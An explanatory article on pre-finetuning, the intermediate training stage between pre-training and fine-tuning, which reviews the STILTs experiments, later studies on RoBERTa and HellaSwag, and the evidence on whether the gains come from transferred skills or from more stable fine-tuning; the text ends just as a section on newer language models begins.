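# Pre-finetuning: the training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and the evidence on when it helps

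## What pre-finetuning is and where it sits in training

Pre-finetuning is a stage in training a machine-learning model. It falls between pre-training, the long general training that a large model gets first, and fine-tuning, the short training on the one task its users want it to do. During pre-finetuning, the model trains on other tasks, or on data related to the final task, in the hope that fine-tuning will then need fewer labelled examples (inputs paired with their correct answers). Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues coined the term in *Muppet* (2021), but the practice is older.

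Training typically has two stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns from a large general corpus, usually without human labels. Fine-tuning then continues to adjust the same weights, the numbers that training changes, using data from one particular task, called the target task or downstream task. Researchers call a labelled task used between these two stages an intermediate task or source task.

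### One model through three stages

Many of the early experiments used BERT, a Google language model described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its larger version has 340 million weights, nearly all of them in the encoder, the shared body of the model, which turns each piece of a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The pre-training text contained 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and the rest from English Wikipedia. Training hides 15% of the word pieces and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of them. In a second exercise, the model predicts whether one passage followed another in the source. Each exercise has its own small output layer, called a head, on top of the encoder.

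Fine-tuning replaces these heads with a new one. BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and the vector for that marker represents the whole input. The new head multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights with one row for each possible answer, which gives each answer a score. A task with two answers needs 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new weights, which start at random values. The encoder's weights start at their pre-trained values, and fine-tuning adjusts both the encoder and the head.

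In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) added a training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. In one of their set-ups, BERT trained first on the MNLI dataset and then on a much smaller one, RTE. Both concern entailment, which is whether a second sentence follows from a first. MNLI allows three answers (it follows, it contradicts, neither) and RTE only two, so the MNLI head would not fit RTE. Phang and colleagues gave each task a new, randomly initialised head and carried over the encoder. They also restarted the optimiser, which computes each change to the weights.

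| Stage | Data | Head | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.3 billion words, unlabelled | Hidden words; next passage | 1,000,000 |
| Pre-finetuning on MNLI | 393,000 labelled pairs | New, three answers | about 49,000 |
| Fine-tuning on RTE | 2,500 labelled pairs | New, two answers | about 310 |

The last two update counts are calculated from batches of 24 pairs and three passes through the data, the maximum number of passes that Phang and colleagues allowed. Their baseline was the same pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned directly on RTE. Researchers commonly discard the middle stage's head, but Aghajanyan and colleagues kept it for some target tasks that the model had already been trained on in that stage.

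### Why the starting point matters when labels are few

About 310 updates leave little room to correct a bad starting point. According to Phang and colleagues, the encoder must change enough to solve a task whose inputs and answers may look nothing like those of pre-training. It must do so without overfitting (memorising the few examples instead of learning what they have in common) or forgetting what it learned before. Both are easier if the weights are already close to values that work well for the target task.

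In symbols, fine-tuning repeats the step

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇J(θₖ),

where θₖ stands for all the weights after k steps, J for the model's error on the target task, ∇J for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use this rule to make a simple point: an earlier stage can act on the outcome only through θ₀, the weights from which the steps begin.

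θ₀ matters more with ten labelled examples than with a thousand, as an invented case illustrates. The task is to pick out complaints among messages, and each message has a hundred yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions money. One feature matches the right answer 80% of the time. The other 99 are unrelated to the answer and match it half the time by chance. In ten labelled examples, the useful feature will typically match eight times. But each useless feature has a 56 in 1,024 chance, about 5.5%, of matching at least eight times, so around five of the 99 will look at least as good, and ten examples are too few to identify the useful one. If an earlier stage narrows the choice to three features, including the useful one, the chance that either of the other two matches at least eight times is about 11%, so the same ten examples will usually be enough.

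With a thousand labels, the useful feature matches about 800 and each of the others about 500, so the narrowing is unnecessary. If the middle stage kept the wrong three features, ten examples cannot recover the right one, and the model does worse than it would have without that stage. This is called negative transfer. In a real network, the middle stage changes how strongly different properties of a text show up in the encoder's vectors, rather than removing any of them, and a property that shows up strongly takes less data to pick out.

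### Neighbouring methods

Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. If the target task is among them and training ends there, there is no separate middle stage. Phang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to a middle stage, sampling each task in proportion to its size. For MNLI and RTE, that means about one step in every 158 is on RTE. Pre-finetuning instead reserves the last stage for the target's examples, and one middle-stage model can be fine-tuned for targets that nobody had in mind when training it. The middle stage may itself be multi-task. The distinction is less clear when the target is also one of the middle-stage tasks, as many of the test tasks of Aghajanyan and colleagues were. A gain on such a task may come partly from extra passes over its own training examples, so it is weaker evidence about what the stage would do for a new task.

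Continued pre-training keeps the pre-training objective, such as predicting hidden words, but uses unlabelled text from a single domain, such as medicine. Pre-finetuning usually changes the objective as well. In *Multi-Task Pre-Finetuning of Lightweight Transformer Encoders for Text Classification and NER*, Zhu, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) define it by objectives closer to the target task and by data that typically carry relevant annotations. They distinguish it from fine-tuning by its large, general data and by an objective that is not tied to one fixed set of labels. Some researchers also use the term when the middle stage trains on unlabelled text chosen for its closeness to the target. Midtraining, a related stage now used for large language models, mixes specialised data into the general data. Liu and colleagues treat continued pre-training as the limiting case of midtraining, in which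 the general share falls to zero.

In-context learning changes no weights. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, before the new question. In-context learning is an alternative to fine-tuning, since both use the same small set of examples. Pre-finetuning can prepare a model for either.

### How little data is "little"

"Few-shot" and "low-resource" are loose terms. Few-shot means a handful of labelled examples, from two to 64 in work on recognising emotion in speech. Low-resource can mean thousands. RTE, with 2,500 pairs, counts as a small dataset, and Phang and colleagues simulated scarcity by cutting larger training sets to 5,000 or 1,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues instead kept a tenth of each training set. A count may also refer to either each class or the whole set, and sixteen examples for each of 39 classes make 624 in total.

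A gain with 1,000 labelled examples is therefore poor evidence of a gain with ten. Experimenters also commonly hold back several hundred labelled examples to choose the best settings or the best run, which someone who has only ten cannot do.

### The tasks that recur

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine English tasks into a benchmark on which much of this research relies. MNLI, RTE and CoLA belong to it. The task types that come up most often are these:

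- Entailment (MNLI, RTE): decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. MNLI draws on ten kinds of source, fiction and transcribed speech among them, and RTE on news and Wikipedia.
- Grammatical acceptability (CoLA): decide whether a sentence is grammatical English. The 8,500 training sentences come from books and articles on linguistics.
- Question answering (SQuAD): find the stretch of a Wikipedia passage that answers a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected more than 100,000 questions for it.
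- Commonsense multiple choice (HellaSwag): choose the likeliest of four endings to a short description. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that other models found hard to reject.
- Named entity recognition: mark the phrases that name people, organisations or places. In the example that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give, these are "Ekeus", "U.N." and "Baghdad". The model must decide about every word, whereas text classification gives one label to a whole text.

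### How researchers measure transfer

The effect of a middle stage is the target-task score with the stage minus the score of a baseline without it. This comparison is meaningful only if both models start from the same pre-trained weights, use the same target data and are fine-tuned with equal care.

The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It overstates a model's ability when one class dominates. For example, if an invented set of 100 messages has 90 neutral and ten angry ones, a model that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 90% but finds none of the angry messages. Macro F1 reflects this failure because it averages F1 over the classes, giving each equal weight. For each class, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class's members that the model finds. In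 this example, F1 is about 0.95 for "neutral" and 0 for "angry", so macro F1 is about 0.47. Opitz (2024) warns in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the name "macro F1" is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. CoLA is scored with the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with uninformed guessing at 0, so gains on CoLA are not directly comparable to gains in accuracy.

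Even with the same data and settings, two runs end with different scores because the new head starts from random weights and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) varied the two separately on BERT and found that each affects the score. On small datasets, some runs, called degenerate runs, fail outright and end near the score of always giving the most frequent answer, which is 53% on RTE.

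The remedy is to repeat each experiment over several seeds and report the average with its standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from that average. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a survey in which 24 of 85 papers used a single fixed seed. Using more seeds does not reduce the sampling error from a small test set. RTE has 277 validation examples, so an accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of about 2.8 points, in addition to any variation between seeds.

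The measured gain also depends on whether a paper reports the average run or the best one. In another invented example, 15 of 20 baseline runs reach 70% and five are degenerate at 53%, for an average of 65.75%. A middle stage that only prevented the failures would raise the average by 4.25 points and leave the best score unchanged. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so comparing the best of 20 runs with the best of five baseline runs could show a gain even if the middle stage had no effect.

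## One labelled task before the target: the STILTs experiments of 2018

Phang and colleagues called their middle stage STILTs, for "Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks". They tried it on the three sentence encoders that then scored best on GLUE. These were BERT; GPT, an early OpenAI model that processes text from left to right and had been trained only on books; and ELMo, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Each model was trained on one large labelled task and then on the target, with a new head and a restarted optimiser at each stage.

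All nine GLUE tasks were targets. No model succeeded on one of them, WNLI, so Phang and colleagues used its most frequent answer for every example. WNLI therefore doesn't contribute to any difference reported here.

### The four intermediate tasks

- **MNLI** (entailment, 393,000 pairs). Earlier researchers had already trained good sentence encoders on entailment.
- **SNLI** (entailment between sentences based on image captions). MNLI covers many kinds of text and SNLI only one, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the text.
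- **QQP** (364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora). The model decides whether two questions mean the same. Phang and colleagues expected this to help with two small GLUE tasks on similar meaning: MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and STS, which asks how similar they are.
- **Swapped words** (600,000 sentences, home-made). Half are intact sentences from a collection of books, and in the other half a program swapped two to four pairs of words at random. The model must tell which are which. BERT and GPT had both seen these books in pre-training, so any effect must come from the new task and not from new text.

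### Scores with full and reduced training sets

The table gives BERT's scores on GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples set aside for comparing models. The averages cover all nine tasks. In the last three columns, each target task had at most 1,000 training examples.

| Middle stage | Average, full data | RTE, full data | CoLA, full data | Average, 1,000 | RTE, 1,000 | CoLA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
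| None | 80.8 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 54.0 |
| MNLI | 82.4 | 83.4 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 82.7 | 44.0 |
| SNLI | 81.4 | 80.1 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 79.1 | 47.6 |
| QQP | 80.9 | 74.7 | 56.8 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 47.5 |
| Swapped words | 77.4 | 59.6 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 43.9 |

With 1,000 examples, training on MNLI first raised the RTE score by 13.7 points and lowered the CoLA score by 10. All four intermediate tasks lowered the CoLA score at both data sizes.

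For the hidden GLUE test set, Phang and colleagues chose the best intermediate task for each target task, or none if skipping that stage worked better. BERT's average score rose from 80.4 to 81.8, then the highest on the benchmark, and its RTE score rose from 70.1 to 80.1. The average rose more for GPT, from 74.1 to 76.9, and for ELMo, from 62.2 to 65.9.

The BERT results only partly support Phang and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit is generally larger when the target has less data. Training on MNLI first raised the average by 1.6 points with full data, 1.2 with at most 5,000 examples and 0.9 with at most 1,000, because the growing loss on CoLA offset the gain on RTE. SNLI did help more with less data, raising the average by 0.6 points with full data and 1.3 with 1,000 examples. Picking the best middle stage for each target raises the average by 1.8 points with full data and 3.1 with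 1,000 examples. About 2.5 of those 3.1 points come from two entailment targets whose middle stage was also an entailment task.

### Why the swapped-word task hurt BERT

The idea for this task came from the paper that introduced CoLA, *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). In it, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman trained older, recurrent networks to tell real sentences from fakes such as "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on CoLA. The best network trained this way scored 34 on CoLA's scale, compared with 28 for a similar network trained only on CoLA.

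The swapped-word stage made BERT worse, even on CoLA. With 1,000 examples, it cut BERT's accuracy from 91.1% to 72.5% on SST, the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, close to guessing among three answers. Yet with full data the same stage raised GPT's average from 75.4 to 76.6, and it was the best of the four stages for ELMo.

Phang and colleagues suggest that the difference between GPT and BERT comes from how each model represents a whole sentence. BERT's next-passage exercise has already prepared the marker's vector for classification. GPT classifies from the vector of the last word piece, which its pre-training never used for classification, and any classification task might prepare it. A result in their appendix gives reason to doubt this explanation. GPT normally keeps predicting the next word as a side task during fine-tuning,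 and without that side task the swapped-word stage lowered its average from 75.3 to 74.9.

This would explain a gain for GPT but not a loss for BERT. CoLA's unacceptable sentences usually contain one small error, as in "Maryann should leaving", while random word swaps produce cruder ones. An encoder trained to detect scrambled word order may become less sensitive to finer errors, though the experiments did not test this.

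### How much of the gain comes from RTE

The GLUE score is a plain average over nine tasks, so a ten-point rise on RTE adds 1.1 points, most of BERT's 1.4-point gain on the test set. CoLA adds another 0.2 points. Its score rose from 60.5 to 62.1 although the chosen model had no middle stage, so the rise must have another source, possibly the 100 restarts from which Phang and colleagues picked their test models for small tasks. The other targets together account for the remaining 0.1 or 0.2 points.

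MNLI and RTE also require nearly the same judgement. A model trained first on MNLI has seen 393,000 examples of almost the same task as RTE, so its gain on RTE resembles what a much larger RTE training set might bring. The result is useful to anyone who has little data for their own task but a lot for a closely related one. It is weak evidence that labelled training improves an encoder in general. Training first on QQP, which is not an entailment task, added only 4.7 points on RTE.

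Even that figure is uncertain, because on small tasks each development score is the best of 20 restarts. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, so the experiment with "at most 5,000" examples repeated the full-data experiment on RTE. The baseline scored 70.0 the first time and 74.0 the second, and the gain from QQP shrank from 4.7 points to 2.5. The gain from MNLI also shrank, from 13.4 points to 9.4, but was large both times.

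Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned plain BERT 625 times each on CoLA, MRPC and RTE, and 225 times on SST, changing only the random seeds. Their best runs beat the published STILTs scores on CoLA (67.6 against 62.1), MRPC (91.4 against 90.9) and SST (95.1 against 93.2). On RTE, their best run reached 77.3, well below the 83.4 that Phang and colleagues had reached with 20 restarts after first training on MNLI.

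Choosing the middle stage separately for each target also has a practical drawback, because it requires labelled development data in addition to the training examples (277 examples for RTE and 1,043 for CoLA). With full training data the choice made little difference, as using MNLI for every target gave 82.4 and using the best choice for each gave 82.6. With 1,000 training examples, the figures were 75.1 and 77.3. The choice therefore mattered more when training data was scarce, which is also when spare labels are hardest to find.

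Phang and colleagues also tested whether a separate stage works better than training on both tasks at once. GPT scored 54.2 on RTE when fine-tuned on RTE alone, 70.4 when trained on MNLI first, and 68.6 when trained on both together. The MNLI data clearly helped, but the 1.8-point gap between the last two scores is within the sampling error of RTE's small development set, so this comparison can't show whether training on MNLI first is better.

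### Fewer failed runs

A middle stage also made the large BERT more reliable. On SST cut to 5,000 examples, five of 20 baseline runs were degenerate, compared with only one when the model was trained on MNLI first. On STS, the number fell from two to none. The spread between runs narrowed even on CoLA, where the best score got worse.

The best score from 20 runs does not reflect this benefit. On the reduced SST set, the best score fell from 93.5 to 92.4 after training on MNLI, but the average would rise from about 82 to about 90 if successful runs score about 92 and failed ones about 51. Someone who trains a single model would therefore expect to gain about eight points from the MNLI stage.

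Two later papers traced many of these failures to the optimiser. Adam, the standard method for computing weight updates, keeps running averages of the gradient (the direction and steepness of the error) and of its square. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam includes a correction. The version of Adam released with BERT omitted it. Without the correction, the step at update t is too large by a factor of

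(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

The factor is about 6.5 at the tenth update and still 1.9 at update 310, roughly where fine-tuning on RTE ends. Fine-tuning on MNLI takes about 49,000 updates, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, found that 48% of RTE runs without the correction ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

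Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that almost no error signal reached the lower layers in a failed run. Small datasets alone did not explain the failures, which almost disappeared when the researchers cut three tasks to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of updates. Restoring the correction and training for 20 passes instead of three raised the average RTE score from 50.9 to 67.3 without an intermediate task. The steadier training that Phang and colleagues observed was a real benefit, but changing the fine-tuning settings can provide much of it with less computation.

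Training on MNLI first still improved RTE after the optimiser was corrected. Zhang and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with the corrected optimiser and reported averages over 20 seeds on examples they had not used to select models. RTE rose from 69.5 to 81.8, while longer training without MNLI brought it only to 72.3. MRPC gained 1.0 point, CoLA 0.9 and STS 0.2. The earlier loss on CoLA did not reappear, but Zhang and colleagues tested only with CoLA's full training set, not with 1,000 examples, where Phang and colleagues had seen the largest drop.

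Starting from a model already trained on MNLI has since become common in benchmarking. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, used this starting point for RTE, MRPC and STS. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) does the same for its new small encoders on the same tasks, after blending the MNLI-trained weights with the original ones. Published scores on these tasks may therefore already reflect an intermediate training stage.

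### A broader test, with mostly negative results

The STILTs experiments tested only four intermediate tasks. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2019) compared many more in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*. They built 53 encoders, some trained from scratch and others based on ELMo or BERT, and trained each one separately on the nine GLUE tasks, producing 477 models. Bowman worked on both studies.

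The BERT experiments covered 14 single intermediate tasks. The baseline averaged 78.8, and only three tasks raised it, MNLI to 79.6, STS to 79.4 and QQP to 79.1. The other 11 lowered it. Five reruns of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gain from QQP is within the noise and the other two gains are modest. Mixing all nine GLUE tasks in the intermediate stage gave 79.6, the same as MNLI alone.

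Tasks in which the model had to write text lowered BERT's scores the most. BERT scored 73.9 after training on translation into German and 74.3 after translation into Russian. Writing replies to Reddit comments and predicting the next sentence of an article gave 75.6 and 75.2. Wang and colleagues suspect forgetting, since these tasks differ most from BERT's pre-training and the scores fell further as they added training data for such tasks. Their ELMo results partly fit this explanation. They froze ELMo's pre-trained layers, which ruled out forgetting in those layers, and German translation raised the average from 71.2 to 72.1. Russian translation still lowered it to 70.4.

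RTE again gained most from MNLI, rising from 69.7 to 76.9. The gain is unlikely to come from rescuing failed runs, because the model was the 12-layer BERT, which Mosbach and colleagues found to be free of the 24-layer model's instability. On the hidden test set, the MNLI-trained model averaged 77.1, below the 78.4 that the BERT paper reported for the same model without a middle stage. Wang and colleagues partly blamed their limited tuning. They kept most settings fixed and ran most experiments only once, so small differences between individual tasks mean little.

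The amount of labelled data did not determine whether an intermediate task helped. Training first on STS, which has 7,000 examples, raised the average score, while training first on QNLI, a question-answering task with 105,000 examples, lowered it to 78.4. A later study of 110 task pairs examined more closely what makes an intermediate task help.

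## Which single tasks help, and why: 110 task pairs and a fake-text test

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested the 110 pairs formed by 11 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*. They used the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT; this version has about 350 million weights. RoBERTa is pre-trained only to predict hidden words, without BERT's next-passage exercise.

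They trained RoBERTa on one of 11 intermediate tasks, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the result on each of 10 target tasks and 25 probing tasks, which are small tests of a single linguistic skill. They ran this sequence three times for every intermediate task and three times without one, for a total of 35 × 12 × 3 = 1,260 fine-tuning runs. Training lasted up to ten passes through the data, or 40 for the smallest tasks, so the baseline had more time to learn than in the STILTs experiments.

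### Average gains and losses

Without a middle stage, RoBERTa averaged 78.2 over the ten targets. The table shows how much each intermediate task changed that average.

| Intermediate task | What the model must do | Training examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answer questions about causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending | 39,905 | +2.0 |
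| CommonsenseQA | Answer general commonsense questions | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | Judge entailment | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| SciTail | Judge entailment in school science | 23,596 | +0.2 |
| SST | Classify film reviews | 67,349 | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | Answer questions about the verbs in a sentence | 44,837 | −1.3 |
| QAMR | Answer questions about any word in a sentence | 73,561 | −1.8 |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
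| SocialIQA | Answer questions about social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG | Give every word a grammatical tag | 38,015 | −9.9 |

Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring complex reasoning and inference tend to work best. The top three fit this description, since all are multiple-choice tests of common sense. But SocialIQA is also a multiple-choice test of common sense, and it hurt performance more than any other task except CCG. They call it a surprising exception, but it weakens their rule, because the average change across MNLI and the four commonsense tasks, including SocialIQA, is about zero.

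The amount of training data does not explain the ranking either. MNLI and QQP are nearly the same size but ended almost eight points apart. CommonsenseQA, the smallest of the 11, came third. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also varied the size of five intermediate tasks and found no consistent effect.

The gains came almost entirely from targets with little data. Cosmos QA added 10.1 points on MultiRC (reading comprehension, 5,100 training examples), 6.0 on COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect, 400 examples), 5.1 on RTE and 2.9 on WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to, 554 examples). These four gains account for 24.1 of the net 26.1 points it added across all targets. On the three largest targets, it changed scores by between −0.4 and +0.1 points. Some of the individual figures are imprecise. COPA, for example, has only 100 validation questions, so each question is worth a full point.

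Many of the large losses look like failed runs. If one of three RTE runs is degenerate, the average falls by about ten points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that degenerate runs became more frequent after training on QQP and SocialIQA. On CB, an entailment task with 250 training examples, the average dropped by 31.0 points after QQP and 21.7 after SocialIQA. They describe QQP as hurting every target, but their results table shows small gains on COPA and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

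### What the probing tasks measured

Pruksachatkun and colleagues used the probing tasks to try to explain the ranking. The probes test whether a model can tell, for example, that two phrases refer to the same person or thing, that the main verb is in the past tense, or that two neighbouring words have been swapped. They treated a model's score on each probe as a measure of that skill, then calculated the rank correlation between every probe and every target, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both. If commonsense training worked by teaching a model to track references, for example, models that did well on the reference probe should also do well on the targets.

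Probes of meaning, including reference, correlated with the target tasks more than most probes of grammar did. But they correlated with many targets, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues could not attribute any particular gain to a particular skill.

The probe scores are hard to interpret partly because Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each probe, so a score depended on whether that fine-tuning succeeded as well as on the model's skill. One probe asks whether someone has swapped "a" and "the" in a sentence. The baseline scored 47.2 on it, and training first on CCG, the worst intermediate task for the targets, raised that by 46.4 points. The probe has a very small training set, and Pruksachatkun and colleagues attribute such gains to failed baseline runs. Training first on QQP cut the score for labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from 98.1 to 0.7. A model that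 had only forgotten some grammar could have relearned it from the probe's training data, so a score near zero suggests that the fine-tuning failed.

Three probes test for a small change to a sentence: two neighbouring words swapped, two clauses reversed, or one word replaced by another of the same type. These are the probes most similar to RoBERTa's pre-training, and all three correlated strongly with the targets. For the clause and replacement probes, almost all of the correlation came from intermediate tasks that did harm. On the replacement probe, SocialIQA lowered the score by 4.1 points, CCG by 3.6 and QQP by 2.5, while Cosmos QA and HellaSwag changed it by 0.2 points or less.

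Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore suspect that forgetting causes part of the losses. The results fit this explanation imperfectly, since training on MNLI lowered the replacement probe score by 1.2 points but still raised the target average. A middle stage that made the model hard to train would also lower both probe and target scores, without erasing any particular knowledge. The researchers proposed continuing to predict hidden words during the middle stage or limiting how far the weights can move. Either remedy could help settle the question, but they tried neither.

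### HellaSwag without the reasoning

Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, questioned the reasoning explanation by examining how HellaSwag was made. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so a model could pick the right ending by detecting human writing, without reasoning about what would happen next.

To check this, they trained RoBERTa on HellaSwag and then removed the premises (the descriptions that the endings are supposed to continue) from the validation questions. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 65.0%. Guessing among four endings gives 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its margin over chance without the premises.

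They then built two intermediate tasks that require little or no common sense:

- **HellaSwag without premises** (40,000 examples). The model sees only the four endings and must find the one that a language model did not write.
- **Wikipedia endings** (30,000 examples). Chang and Lu cut Wikipedia sentences in half and had GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, write three alternative second halves. The model must choose the original. RoBERTa had already seen Wikipedia in pre-training, so the real text taught it nothing new.

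The targets included RTE, WiC, SocialIQA, MedNLI (an entailment task built from clinical notes) and WinoGrande (a larger, harder version of WSC). Chang and Lu ran 36 trials for each pair of tasks, combining three learning rates, three batch sizes, two warm-up settings and two random seeds. This gives a much better picture of failed runs than three trials do. But the average includes settings that a careful user would reject after a few tests, so it partly measures how well a model tolerates poor settings.

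Both artificial tasks helped about as much as the full HellaSwag, even on the clinical and commonsense targets. They raised the best scores and greatly reduced the number of degenerate runs. Training on only 2,000 examples of premise-free HellaSwag noticeably improved results on RTE, WiC and the version of WinoGrande with about 2,500 training examples. Chang and Lu doubt that so few examples could add much linguistic knowledge to a model pre-trained on billions of words.

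The smallest version of WinoGrande has 160 training examples. Without a middle stage, RoBERTa barely learned from them, and its training error stayed almost constant. A model with 350 million weights can easily memorise 160 answers, so a lack of common sense can't explain why it failed to fit them. The middle stage made training succeed more often and raised the best score. With 2,500 and 10,000 examples, the best score improved less, but the average still rose clearly because some runs without the middle stage continued to fail.

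The measured gain from an intermediate task depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier study, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported that HellaSwag raised RTE from 83.5 to 88.3, a gain of 4.8 points. Chang and Lu, who searched over more settings on each target, reached almost the same score with HellaSwag, 88.4, but their baseline was 85.6, so the gain was only 2.8 points.

### Two tasks that did not work

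Chang and Lu tested whether practice at telling good text from bad is enough to prepare RoBERTa for fine-tuning, in which case the choice of task would hardly matter. They used CoLA and a version of HellaSwag in which they shuffled the words of the fake endings. The table shows the change in average and best accuracy over the trials.

| Middle stage | MedNLI, average / best | WiC, average / best | WinoGrande (2,500), average / best |
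|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +1.3 / +0.2 | +3.9 / −0.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
| Shuffled endings | +1.4 / 0.0 | +2.8 / −0.9 | −1.7 / −3.5 |

On WinoGrande, both tasks lowered the average and the best score, which is good evidence that not every true-or-false task helps. The results on the other two targets are more ambiguous, because the average rose while the best score hardly moved. The small falls on WiC are within the sampling error of about 1.8 points for its 638 validation examples. Even a poorly chosen task may prevent some bad runs without improving the good ones.

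The shuffled endings are especially informative because they use the same source text as HellaSwag but change how a model can identify the wrong answer. A model can spot a scrambled ending from word order alone, but to spot a fluent artificial ending, it has to consider the whole sentence. The swapped-word task in the STILTs experiments had a similar flaw and also harmed BERT.

Chang and Lu suggest that a useful middle stage teaches RoBERTa to collect the meaning of the whole input in the marker's vector. RoBERTa's pre-training gives it little practice at this. They present this as an unverified hypothesis and say they have no convincing explanation of why their tasks work.

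One of Chang and Lu's results complicates the claim that the artificial tasks teach no relevant skill. WinoGrande and SocialIQA can use the same multiple-choice head as the artificial tasks, so they could test the models on both without fine-tuning. Plain RoBERTa with an untrained head scored 35.0% on SocialIQA, close to guessing among three answers. It scored 44.0% after training on premise-free HellaSwag and 43.2% after the Wikipedia task. On WinoGrande, its score rose from 52.3% to 56.4% and 54.3%, respectively.

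Easier fine-tuning can't explain these gains, since no fine-tuning took place. Choosing the text that a person is more likely to have written is similar to choosing the more plausible answer, and some of that judgement evidently carried over. Chang and Lu acknowledge that their tasks may still involve some reasoning, depending on how reasoning is defined. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) write in *Where to start?* that Chang and Lu rejected the skills hypothesis, but Chang and Lu don't go that far.

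### Skills gained or easier fine-tuning

If pre-finetuning helps by teaching skills, the gain should depend on what its task and the target task have in common, and should remain even when the baseline is trained well. If it helps by making the model easier to fine-tune, unrelated tasks should work too, and better training methods should give much of the same benefit without extra labeled data.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the second explanation. Using the corrected optimiser, they reset between one and six of BERT's top layers to random values before fine-tuning. This removes some knowledge and adds none, yet average accuracy on MNLI cut to 1,000 examples rose from 52.2% to 66.4%. Training for longer without the reset gave 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT's top layers may be too specialised for the pre-training exercise, which makes them a poor starting point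 for other tasks. A middle stage also lets these layers adapt, which may explain some of its benefit.

Resetting layers helped RTE much less, raising it from 69.5% to 72.6%, compared with 81.8% after training on MNLI first. MNLI and RTE are very similar tasks, so the remaining nine points are the best evidence that a skill transferred. But MNLI's advantage depended on the model. With RoBERTa, Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that MNLI raised RTE by only 3.1 points, while Cosmos QA raised it by 5.1 and HellaSwag by 4.8. These differences are small for a test with 278 examples, but they are no evidence that practice at entailment helped more than practice at common sense. RoBERTa already scored 83.5% on RTE and probably had less to learn about entailment than BERT did.

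Choshen and colleagues tested a wider set of tasks, using 22 English classification datasets as both intermediate and target tasks, with five seeds for each pair. Only about one intermediate model in six was a better starting point than plain RoBERTa, and the good ones tended to help many targets, related or not. The relation between tasks still had some effect. Entailment targets gained 0.63 points on average when the intermediate task was also entailment, and lost 2.68 when it came from a mixed group of general tasks. But the entailment models improved the general targets even more, by 1.26 points.

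They also trained 20 models on MNLI that differed only in their random seeds. All 20 scored between 86.5% and 87.5% on MNLI, but after fine-tuning on the general targets, their averages ranged from 74.5 to 79 and did not correlate with their MNLI scores. A model's score on the intermediate task is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will transfer. Two models can solve MNLI equally well with different weights, and some weights are a better starting point for fine-tuning.

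For encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, easier fine-tuning better explains the gains from unrelated tasks, especially when the baseline often fails. A transferred skill matters most when the intermediate task closely matches the target and the model is still weak at it. Neither explanation fully accounts for the tasks that failed to help, because CoLA and the shuffled endings also gave the encoder practice at classification.

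### Tests on newer language models

Recent language models write their answers in words, so fine-tuning them usually doesn't require a new head. The new head caused one of the problems that a middle stage could solve for RoBERTa. If a middle stage still helps recent models, the benefit must come from something else.

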